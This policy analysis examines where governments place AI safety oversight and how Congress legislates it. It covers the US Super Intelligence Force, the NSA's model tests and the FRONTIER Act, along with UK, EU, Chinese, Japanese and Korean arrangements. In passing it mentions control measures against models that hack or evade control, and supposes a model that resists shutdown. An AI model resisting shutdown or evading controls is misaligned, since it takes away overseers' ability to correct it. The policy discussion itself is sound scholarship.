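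Democrats in Congress doubted that the Force would produce enforceable rules. Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Even without powers of its own, the Force could influence policy because several members run departments or agencies that have them. The FTC, for instance, can sue companies for deceptive or unfair practices.

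In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which serves as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. The founding memorandum, dated 13 October, covers crimes committed with AI, the protection of American technology, and advice on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force absorbed an earlier one that the department had created to challenge state AI laws, so the same group will help decide how to prosecute people who misuse AI and which rules to oppose.

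### The White House Accord

Five days before Trump announced the Force, he and the executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments in four layers. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. They also promised an internal team to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the checks.

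Trump called the accord morally binding and described the approach as self-policing. By early November, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance. When officials met the companies again in early December, the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a report from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The companies want the independent committee that will assess their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.

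The accord covers loss of control as well as misuse, so its scope is wider than that of the NSA's cyber tests. But it gives no public body the right to see an audit or act on one. No American agency has to approve a frontier model, whereas even the 737 MAX needed a regulator's approval. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that the government's own testers now lack a clear mission because the largest companies are also being encouraged to build or hire evaluators.

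### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's January 2025 plan to build computing capacity and spread the use of AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The government titled its announcement "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth". Kyle said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

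The institute's research changed less than its new name might suggest. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. In December it published a report on trends in frontier models' capabilities, including in biology and hacking. It works with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, but it remains in a civilian department.

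The institute's task is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI, so its staff do not have to promote the industry, but the minister above them does. The institute has no founding statute, and a technology secretary can redirect it without a vote in Parliament, as Kyle did. Developers give it access to models under voluntary agreements, and it has no power to compel them or to stop a release. A company that found the institute's tests inconvenient could therefore offer less access next time, although refusing an institute with a good reputation might be embarrassing.

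### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has a much clearer duty to promote AI. It is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department. In a January 2024 decision, the Commission made the Office responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and for supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI. When the Commission organised the Office later that year, it created separate units for AI safety, regulation and innovation. DG CONNECT also funds "AI factories", where companies and researchers can use public supercomputers to train models.

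The EU's AI Office has far stronger powers over frontier models than the American or British institutes. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If a developer breaks the rules or refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

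These powers legally belong to the Commission as a whole. The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the commissioners can decide not to act even if the Office's specialists conclude that a model is dangerous. The commissioners are also responsible for industrial policy and trade relations with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but no one outside the Commission has an equally simple way to challenge a decision not to act.

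The AI Act provides a partial check through a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Office must consider the alert but does not have to agree with it. This is close to Biber's remedy of letting an outside body comment. The check would be more effective if the panel routinely published its alerts, since the Office would then have to explain any disagreement.

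### China and Japan

Chinese leaders' speeches and plans usually present "development and security" as goals to pursue together. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can refer to protection against an AI system that escapes control, a foreign spy or a text that the Communist Party considers subversive. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services state that the government gives equal weight to development and security.

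In China, different bodies lead on AI development and AI security. The National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the ministries for industry and for science promote AI development and adoption. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on much of the security side, alongside the police and state security ministries. The Administration is both a government agency and the office of a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, so the party leadership can settle disputes between the two goals. Several of the development ministries also signed the 2023 rules, which would have given those ministries a chance to soften the rules.

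In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. These powers are stronger than those of any American AI body, but they were designed mainly to control content and data. They might not cover a hazardous model that a laboratory used only internally.

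The best-known Chinese document on frontier hazards, the AI Safety Governance Framework, has much less legal force. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first published it in September 2024. The latest edition, which Zhao described, is still only guidance. Companies had to take TC260's earlier technical guidance on generative AI services seriously, however, because reviewers used it to assess new services. Regulators could make the framework more important in the same way without passing a new law.

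China also has a counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented in February 2025. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes and has no regulatory powers. Its members can discuss hazards with foreign specialists, but they can't commit the Cyberspace Administration to anything.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the industry ministry supervises. Before the Fukushima accident, the same ministry housed the country's nuclear inspectors. Several other ministries take part in the institute's work. The institute mostly produces guides and testing methods, and it cannot issue orders to companies. Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote AI. It put the prime minister in charge of a national AI strategy office.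 The law created no fines, but the government can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and advise the companies involved.

### Whether safety bodies should be close to security agencies

The United States has gone furthest in giving AI safety work to security officials, since the NSA designates covered models and the Director of National Intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models because of cybersecurity and national security risks. Gottheimer would give them that role by law. Clayton calls the technology a "national security issue", according to KUNR.

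The best argument for this arrangement is access to information. The NSA knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that it cannot reveal to most civilian officials, so it can judge whether a model's hacking skills would make a practical difference to an attacker. CAISI's 2025 mission text limited the centre's evaluations of dangerous capabilities to unclassified work, so it would need help from the security agencies to make the same judgment.

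Security agencies are also used to keeping secrets. A developer may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if it trusts the government to protect the model from theft, and a published test of a model's weapons skills could help someone build a weapon. Trump's June order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property.

Others, cited but not named by the Associated Press, argue that moving closer to the president would bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. The centre needs both, because an office with an acting head and $10 million has little chance of stopping a decision that the Pentagon or a large company wants. Clayton can take a concern directly to the president, but that helps only if Clayton wants to raise it. Officials who depend on the president's attention may also learn to avoid findings that he dislikes.

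Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, thinks that the appointments of Clayton and Michael frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Though important, most of those risks fall outside the narrow sense of AI safety used here, and someone mainly worried about catastrophes might accept leaving them out. But a security focus can also leave out catastrophes. The NSA's tests under the June order measure only cyber capabilities, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or resist attempts to shut it down, without meeting the definition of a covered frontier model.

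Governments can avoid this narrowing, but only by deliberately giving the security agency a wider list of hazards, since its existing staff will know most about spies and hackers. The Force's reported remit includes biological threats, and the NSA helped write the October practices on agents that evade control. Britain's institute kept working on loss of control after ministers put "security" in its name.

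Toh also argues that officials should explain such important decisions in public. The June order lets the government share its classified assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate, but does not require it to publish anything. If the NSA decided that a model was not dangerous enough to be covered, outsiders could not check that judgement. Even the developer's competitors might not know that the NSA had examined the model.

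Where a government places its safety body may affect secrecy less than Toh's argument suggests. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, while it was still part of a civilian department and before the Force existed. The British institute, which works closely with intelligence specialists, continued to publish. Requiring publication might therefore improve public scrutiny more than moving a body to another ministry. For example, a legislature could require each body to publish its conclusions about a model and allow it to withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

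Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in the public interest. This standard counts more against the Force, whose four named leaders are all political appointees, than against the NSA, where most of the staff are career officials. CAISSI's recent turnover shows that civilian bodies are not guaranteed stable, expert leadership either.

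The NSA has another conflict of interest. It defends American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is a hazard to the networks the agency defends but useful for breaking into others, and one aim of the June order is to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". An NSA official might sincerely want to contain such a model and still prefer that the agency keep using it. The offshore regulators who both leased the seabed and inspected the rigs were in a similar position, though their competing goal was revenue rather than intelligence.

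Britain's arrangement avoids some of this conflict by letting a civilian institute draw on intelligence specialists while keeping control of its own findings. This probably makes its work slower and gives it less classified detail. Like CAISI, the British institute also lacks compulsory powers. If a company refuses access to an unreleased model, neither body can compel it, even with good relations with security agencies.

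## Separate safety laws and combined AI packages

Only a legislature can give the American and British testing centres the power to compel companies. Legislators can change safety rules through three kinds of legislation. A safety-only statute deals with AI hazards and little else. A combined AI statute puts safety rules alongside research funding, job training, trade or other AI policy. A rider to a bill on another subject can add or remove a safety rule.

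A safety-only bill, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, has to win a majority on its own. Its sponsors accept this because their colleagues can see what they are voting for and nobody will oppose the bill over a dispute about research grants.

Sponsors usually choose a combined bill to win allies. In April 2026 Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which would combine more than 20 earlier proposals into six titles, according to Broadband Breakfast. The sponsors of each proposal have a reason to vote for the others. A combined bill can also offer something in return for an unpopular provision. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes a bill that would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but also impose many federal duties. The article describes a gap between the bill's "stated deregulatory purpose and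 its actual regulatory density".

A rider is useful for a measure that would struggle to get its own vote, because the sponsor can rely on support for the larger bill. Republicans tried this twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

### How preemption moved from bill to bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. They were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal money. Senate Republicans therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain broadband grants. But reconciliation also lets senators force votes on amendments, and on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin probably overstates the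 opposition, since members had little reason to support a measure that was clearly going to lose. Still, an unpopular provision can pass as part of a popular bill only if opponents cannot get a separate vote on it.

Later that year, Republican leaders tried to put a single federal AI standard in the annual defence bill. Trump asked Congress to do this in November, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way. Members of both parties objected, and in early December Scalise conceded that the bill would not include the standard. Adding a provision to a must-pass bill can help it become law, but it can also get the provision dropped. The defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the negotiators who write the final text tend to leave out anything that might lose it many votes.

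Trump then acted without Congress. Like the Senate's moratorium, Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 used broadband money as leverage. It also directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft statement that federal rules can implicitly override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

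None of these steps had the force of a statute, but state safety rules still weakened. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that covered uses such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, it replaced that law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original from the AI company xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original law.

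In Utah, the White House opposed a frontier safety bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but in February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session.

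Companies have a practical argument for a national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says some state laws require online services to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". CCIA's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, also accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but wants it to match the strongest state protections.

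### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered a federal safety regime in exchange for preemption of state law. Only five of its 46 sections would set up the rules for frontier developers, and a sixth would override state law, according to the contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Other sections would create AI centres at community colleges, raise penalties for AI-assisted fraud, require employers to disclose when AI contributed to mass layoffs, and commission a review of liquid cooling in data centres. The sponsors took many provisions from existing bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper.

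Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, guesses in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the workforce, cybersecurity and research sections of the June draft were "horse-trading machinery" to win support. Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan left them out of the FRONTIER Act, which has nine sections and 74 pages, down from 269 pages in the draft. The comparison below uses the texts of both bills and two documents titled *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one on the June draft and one (2026) on the FRONTIER Act.

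| Clause | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, over three years |
| Very large developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, over three years |
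| Safety plan | Large developers | Large developers |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, and large developers must also report catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers audit every large developer and judge whether its safety plan is adequate | Every large developer gets a yearly audit, but licensed verifiers judge only the very large ones |
| Emergency power to stop a model | No | Yes, for the commerce secretary |
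| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Regulator | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically target model development, for three years | Those that put duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, with no expiry date |
| Other programmes | Workforce, research, cybersecurity, fraud, standards abroad | None |

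The new thresholds would tighten the rules for some laboratories and loosen them for others. A young laboratory that has earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be too small to need a safety plan or an audit under the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act would require both. A laboratory that earns $1 billion a year and has spent $3 billion on AI would face looser rules. The June draft would have had a licensed verifier judge whether its safety plan was good enough, while the FRONTIER Act would only have an auditor check that the company followed the plan. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator could not extend the law to cover those models.

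The change of regulator removed a dual mandate to promote AI and oversee its safety. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, but its first two listed purposes were to ensure American leadership in AI and to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary would write safety rules, receive incident reports and license verifiers. The sponsors' summary lists no duty for the post to promote AI. The commerce secretary would still appoint the under secretary and could issue or lift an emergency order without the under secretary's agreement.

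An emergency order could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Because orders could cover internal use, they could apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover. Under the bill text on Trahan's website, these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A law giving Homeland Security the power to shut models down for the same reason, as the AI Kill Switch Act proposes, would have to refer expressly to the bill's section on emergency orders.

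Even the narrower bill doesn't fully separate safety from capability. Under both versions, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate how useful a model is, and could accept more danger from a very useful one. The bill also relies on private verifiers, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no independent market for such checks exists yet, so the government should do them itself at first. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's watchdog to report on this market every year.

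Narrowing the bill also removed a safety provision. The June draft would have barred AI companies from punishing employees who report violations of federal AI law, but the FRONTIER Act has no such protection. Parshall finds the omission odd because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident, yet an employee who did so could lose their job. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act as the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft. This suggests committee boundaries influenced what stayed in, since whistleblower protection mostly falls under labour law.

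### Whether narrowing won support

The three leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, Lieu, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft's preemption clause, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged that its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

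Opinion improved after the revision. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it meaningfully better than the draft. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party. But the favourable comments come from *What They're Saying*, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, so they are not a fair sample. The release does not quote CCIA.

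It is hard to separate the effect of narrowing the bill from other changes in those seven weeks. The sponsors also added the emergency power, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before they introduced the bill. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of frontier developers, credited the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". Nobody quoted in the release praised the removal of the workforce or research programmes. These comments are some evidence that the changes to preemption and the safety rules probably mattered more to these groups than dropping the unrelated sections.

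Advocates praised the bill, but on 9 September LegiScan still listed no action since the House had referred it to two committees in July. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. Bullock himself thought passing the bill would be "a pretty heavy lift".

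### State laws and the change from a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targeted three narrow frontier safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft borrowed from all three. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described the draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as turning leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the national rules.

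The July clause covered fewer subjects than the June one, but it was permanent and would have taken effect before the federal rules were ready. Developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans, but the clause did not delay preemption. AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready. The clause also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" but does not specify whether a duty in an existing state law counts as new. The sponsors' summary implies that such a duty does count, but a state could argue otherwise in court.

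On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and order the shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are only proposals, but Newsom had already signed SB 813, a law on independent verifiers.

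The June draft would probably have invalidated the cap and the testing during development for three years, because both regulate how companies build models. The July clause would have permanently blocked the independent testing, but its wording might have allowed the cap and the shutdown orders, because neither is a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. California could then have restricted a company's most sensitive research but not required an outside audit of it. This odd result arises because the clause preempts state rules based on whether they serve the same functions as the federal law, not on how much they burden companies.

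The day after Newsom's announcement, Trahan released her outline, which would replace the July clause with "floor preemption" and so leave stricter state laws in force. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised bill would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The two sponsors had agreed to drop most of their original package, but had not agreed to drop its promise of a single national rule.

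Two other bills appeared soon afterwards. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a SAFE AI Act in November and then published a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revised bill. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

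A federal floor removes much of what companies would have gained from the bargain. In June they could expect three years without state rules on model development in return for federal duties. With a floor, they would have the federal duties and could still face stricter rules in California. Federal safety rules would then have to pass mainly on their own support. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, so even if they all agreed, they would need four Republicans to end debate, and Trump could still veto the bill. A ceiling has also become harder to pass because Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject one.

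Courts or regulators would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, even when the state and federal laws are each stricter in one respect. For example, a state might require reports within three days but only when someone is injured, while the federal law allows fifteen days but also covers near misses. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing laws duty by duty, so that the shorter deadline and the wider definition both apply.

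### Chip limits in the defence bill

While the frontier safety bills waited, members of Congress tried to limit chip sales to China through the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Lau and colleagues write that it might include provisions from the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would indefinitely ban companies from selling China their best chips or letting Chinese users access them remotely. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. At the start of December, lawmakers were still circulating possible wording.

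A scandal gave the riders momentum. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned, following pressure from Trump, and members of both parties criticised how the administration had policed chip sales. The scandal only partly explains why chip limits were a candidate for the defence bill and model safety was not. Limits on what a rival can buy also fit easily into a bill about defence, and they don't require Congress to decide what happens to California's laws, the question that divided the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.

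Timing also mattered, because negotiators need finished wording to attach, and by 29 November Trahan had published only an outline of her revision. The AI Kill Switch Act had a full text, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, but it was still in committee in late November.

The preemption attempt of 2025 and the chip riders of 2026 both used the defence bill, but only the chip riders had support from the leaders of both House parties. Advocates of a safety rule could also use the bill if they had similar support. The rule would then depend on negotiations about weapons and military pay, and might have to fit a defence purpose. A duty to protect model weights from foreign spies would fit more easily than a duty to tell the public about accidents.

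### Combined laws in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act is close to what the June draft would have been if Congress had passed it. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one text in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It supports research, training data, data centres and small companies, and sets duties for AI developers. Companies must tell users when they are using generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents.

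Combining industry support and safeguards in one bill probably helped the Korean law pass, since it gave supporters of each a reason to vote for it. But the safeguards are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The science ministry, which promotes the industry, also enforces most of the duties. The light penalties may reflect a bargain within the package, but Korean legislators might have set penalties just as light in a safety-only law.

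Japan's 2025 AI law, which is mainly promotional, combines the two aims with even fewer duties and no fines. Under the law, companies should try to cooperate with government policy, but there are no special rules for frontier models. Japanese ministers can still apply older laws on privacy, product safety or copyright to AI companies.

### The EU's delay and Britain's missing bill

The EU's AI Act also has several purposes, but it consists mostly of safeguards, and the EU funds computing centres and research through other programmes. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

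Competitiveness influenced later decisions about the EU's AI Act, even though the law contained many safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an Omnibus, a bill that amends several rules at once, to simplify the Act and make European companies more competitive. The Commission also said that the technical standards companies needed were late. It put the AI changes in a separate bill from its privacy and data proposals so that disputes over privacy and data would not delay them. The AI Omnibus became law in July 2026. It postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

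The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule, and they began in August 2026. The duties it postponed mostly concern discrimination, individual rights and ordinary product safety, so the delay weakened those protections more than it weakened frontier safety. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or depict child abuse. Like the American packages, it combined relief for companies with a new restriction that few politicians would want to oppose.

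Britain has no comparable law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers first planned a short bill to introduce them. They delayed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In 2025 they began to favour a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which musicians, publishers and AI companies were openly disputing. By September 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill. A short bill might also have failed, because ministers worried that regulation would drive AI companies away, but adding copyright gave them a second dispute to settle before they could legislate on safety.

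## Which legislative committee handles AI safety

The contents of an AI bill in the US Congress partly determine which committee handles it. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced matching bills to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, but the House bill went to Oversight and Government Reform, which handles the organisation of federal departments. If Casar had given the same powers to the existing Commerce Department, his bill would probably have gone to Energy and Commerce.

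The choice of committee matters because its chair decides which bills reach a vote and which hearings take place. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that chairs can usually also issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). A bill about AI hazards may therefore depend on a chair who is mainly interested in research, exports or defence.

### How committees acquire new subjects

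The political scientist David King explained in *Turf Wars* (1997) how committees gain control of subjects that the written rules of Congress do not mention. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises where to send a new bill by judging which committee's existing work it most resembles. That choice becomes a precedent for later bills. Members who want a subject for their own committee therefore write bills that resemble its existing work, and hold hearings to show that they know the field. Formal changes to the rules come later and mostly confirm these precedents.

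The AI bills of 2026 fit this account fairly well. The FRONTIER Act and Gottheimer's bill both went to committees their sponsors sit on. Trahan is on Energy and Commerce, Obernolte chairs the research subcommittee of Science, and Gottheimer is on Intelligence. The sponsors may have had other reasons for relying on the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, but the referrals could still influence where later bills go.

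Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that moving an issue to another institution, or venue, can change policy. Each venue has its own participants and view of the problem. People who keep losing in one venue look for another where members are more sympathetic, and a policy that was stable for decades can then change within a few years. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used an unusual venue when he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. His subcommittee has jurisdiction over disaster management, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

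### What each committee asks about AI

| Committee | Usual concern | Typical witnesses | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | Companies, products and consumers | Executives, trade associations, consumer groups | Rules for companies |
| House Science | Research and discovery | Scientists, heads of research agencies | Laws on research agencies and technical standards |
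| Armed Services, in each chamber | Military strength and foreign threats | Defence officials, officers, contractors | The annual defence bill |
| House Foreign Affairs | Rivals and allies | Diplomats, export officials | Export controls |
| Intelligence, in each chamber | Spies and hackers | Intelligence officials, often in private | Access to secrets |

The House Science Committee has mostly presented AI as an opportunity. Its *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) announced a session on 1 December about how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery". In January the same subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the administration's plan for AI. Obernolte opened that hearing by saying that a federal framework must keep the United States in the lead (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Six months later he co-sponsored the FRONTIER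 Act, so a committee's usual concerns do not stop its members from working on safety.

Members also raise AI hazards at hearings on other topics. At an April 2026 roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how districts could attract AI firms, while Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Others raised pornography, energy use and the war with Iran, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Safety was only one of several topics members raised, even though the session was entirely about AI.

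Committees also differ in what they know. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls in the House, and the Banking Committee handles them in the Senate. So after the Nvidia scandal, the chairman of Foreign Affairs released the chip licensing records, while Banking questioned Jensen Huang in public. Solender and Curi (2026), in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang*, report that Republicans left the House Intelligence Committee out of the House's private questioning of Huang. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, report that Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's best chips had reached China.

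### The choices for January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and can change this arrangement. Any member can introduce a bill, but only some committees can report one, meaning they can amend it and send it to the whole chamber. A new panel would have that power only if the resolution creating the panel granted it.

| Option | Who has to approve it | Could it report bills? | Position in early December 2026 |
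|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committees only | Nobody | Yes, each on its own subjects | What happens if leaders do nothing |
| Senate select committee | The Senate | Only if the Senate grants the power | Hickenlooper and others want one |
| Joint committee | Both chambers | Only if both grant the power | Van Hollen wants one |
| House select committee | The House | Only if the House grants the power | Hakeem Jeffries had not ruled it out in October |

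Select committees differ in whether they can report bills. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence can, but the House Select Committee on the CCP, which covers competition with China, can only investigate and recommend. The House committee also shows how strongly a founding purpose can frame a subject. Its *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

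Two other Democrats, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, had asked for a Senate select committee before Hickenlooper did. Luján's version would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). He argued that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not replace a lasting institution that builds expertise and produces legislation. But he left the committee's jurisdiction open, according to the same article, and Hickenlooper did not ask for power to report bills either. Luján and Hickenlooper both promised that the new committee would complement the existing ones.

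A Senate majority could create such a committee by resolution. But opponents can filibuster the resolution, so Democrats might need the same four Republican votes they would need to pass a bill. The House could create its panel by simple majority in the rules package it adopts in January. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that party leaders settle most such questions informally in the weeks before.

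Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee, with members from both chambers, because AI "covers so many different areas". His reason supports gathering AI policy in one place, but not separating safety from the rest of it. Congress already has joint committees, but most, including the Joint Economic Committee, cannot report bills. That committee's 2024 hearing on AI was about economic growth and better government, and two of the four witnesses came from the American Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute, both free-market think tanks (Miller 2024, *Transcript*).

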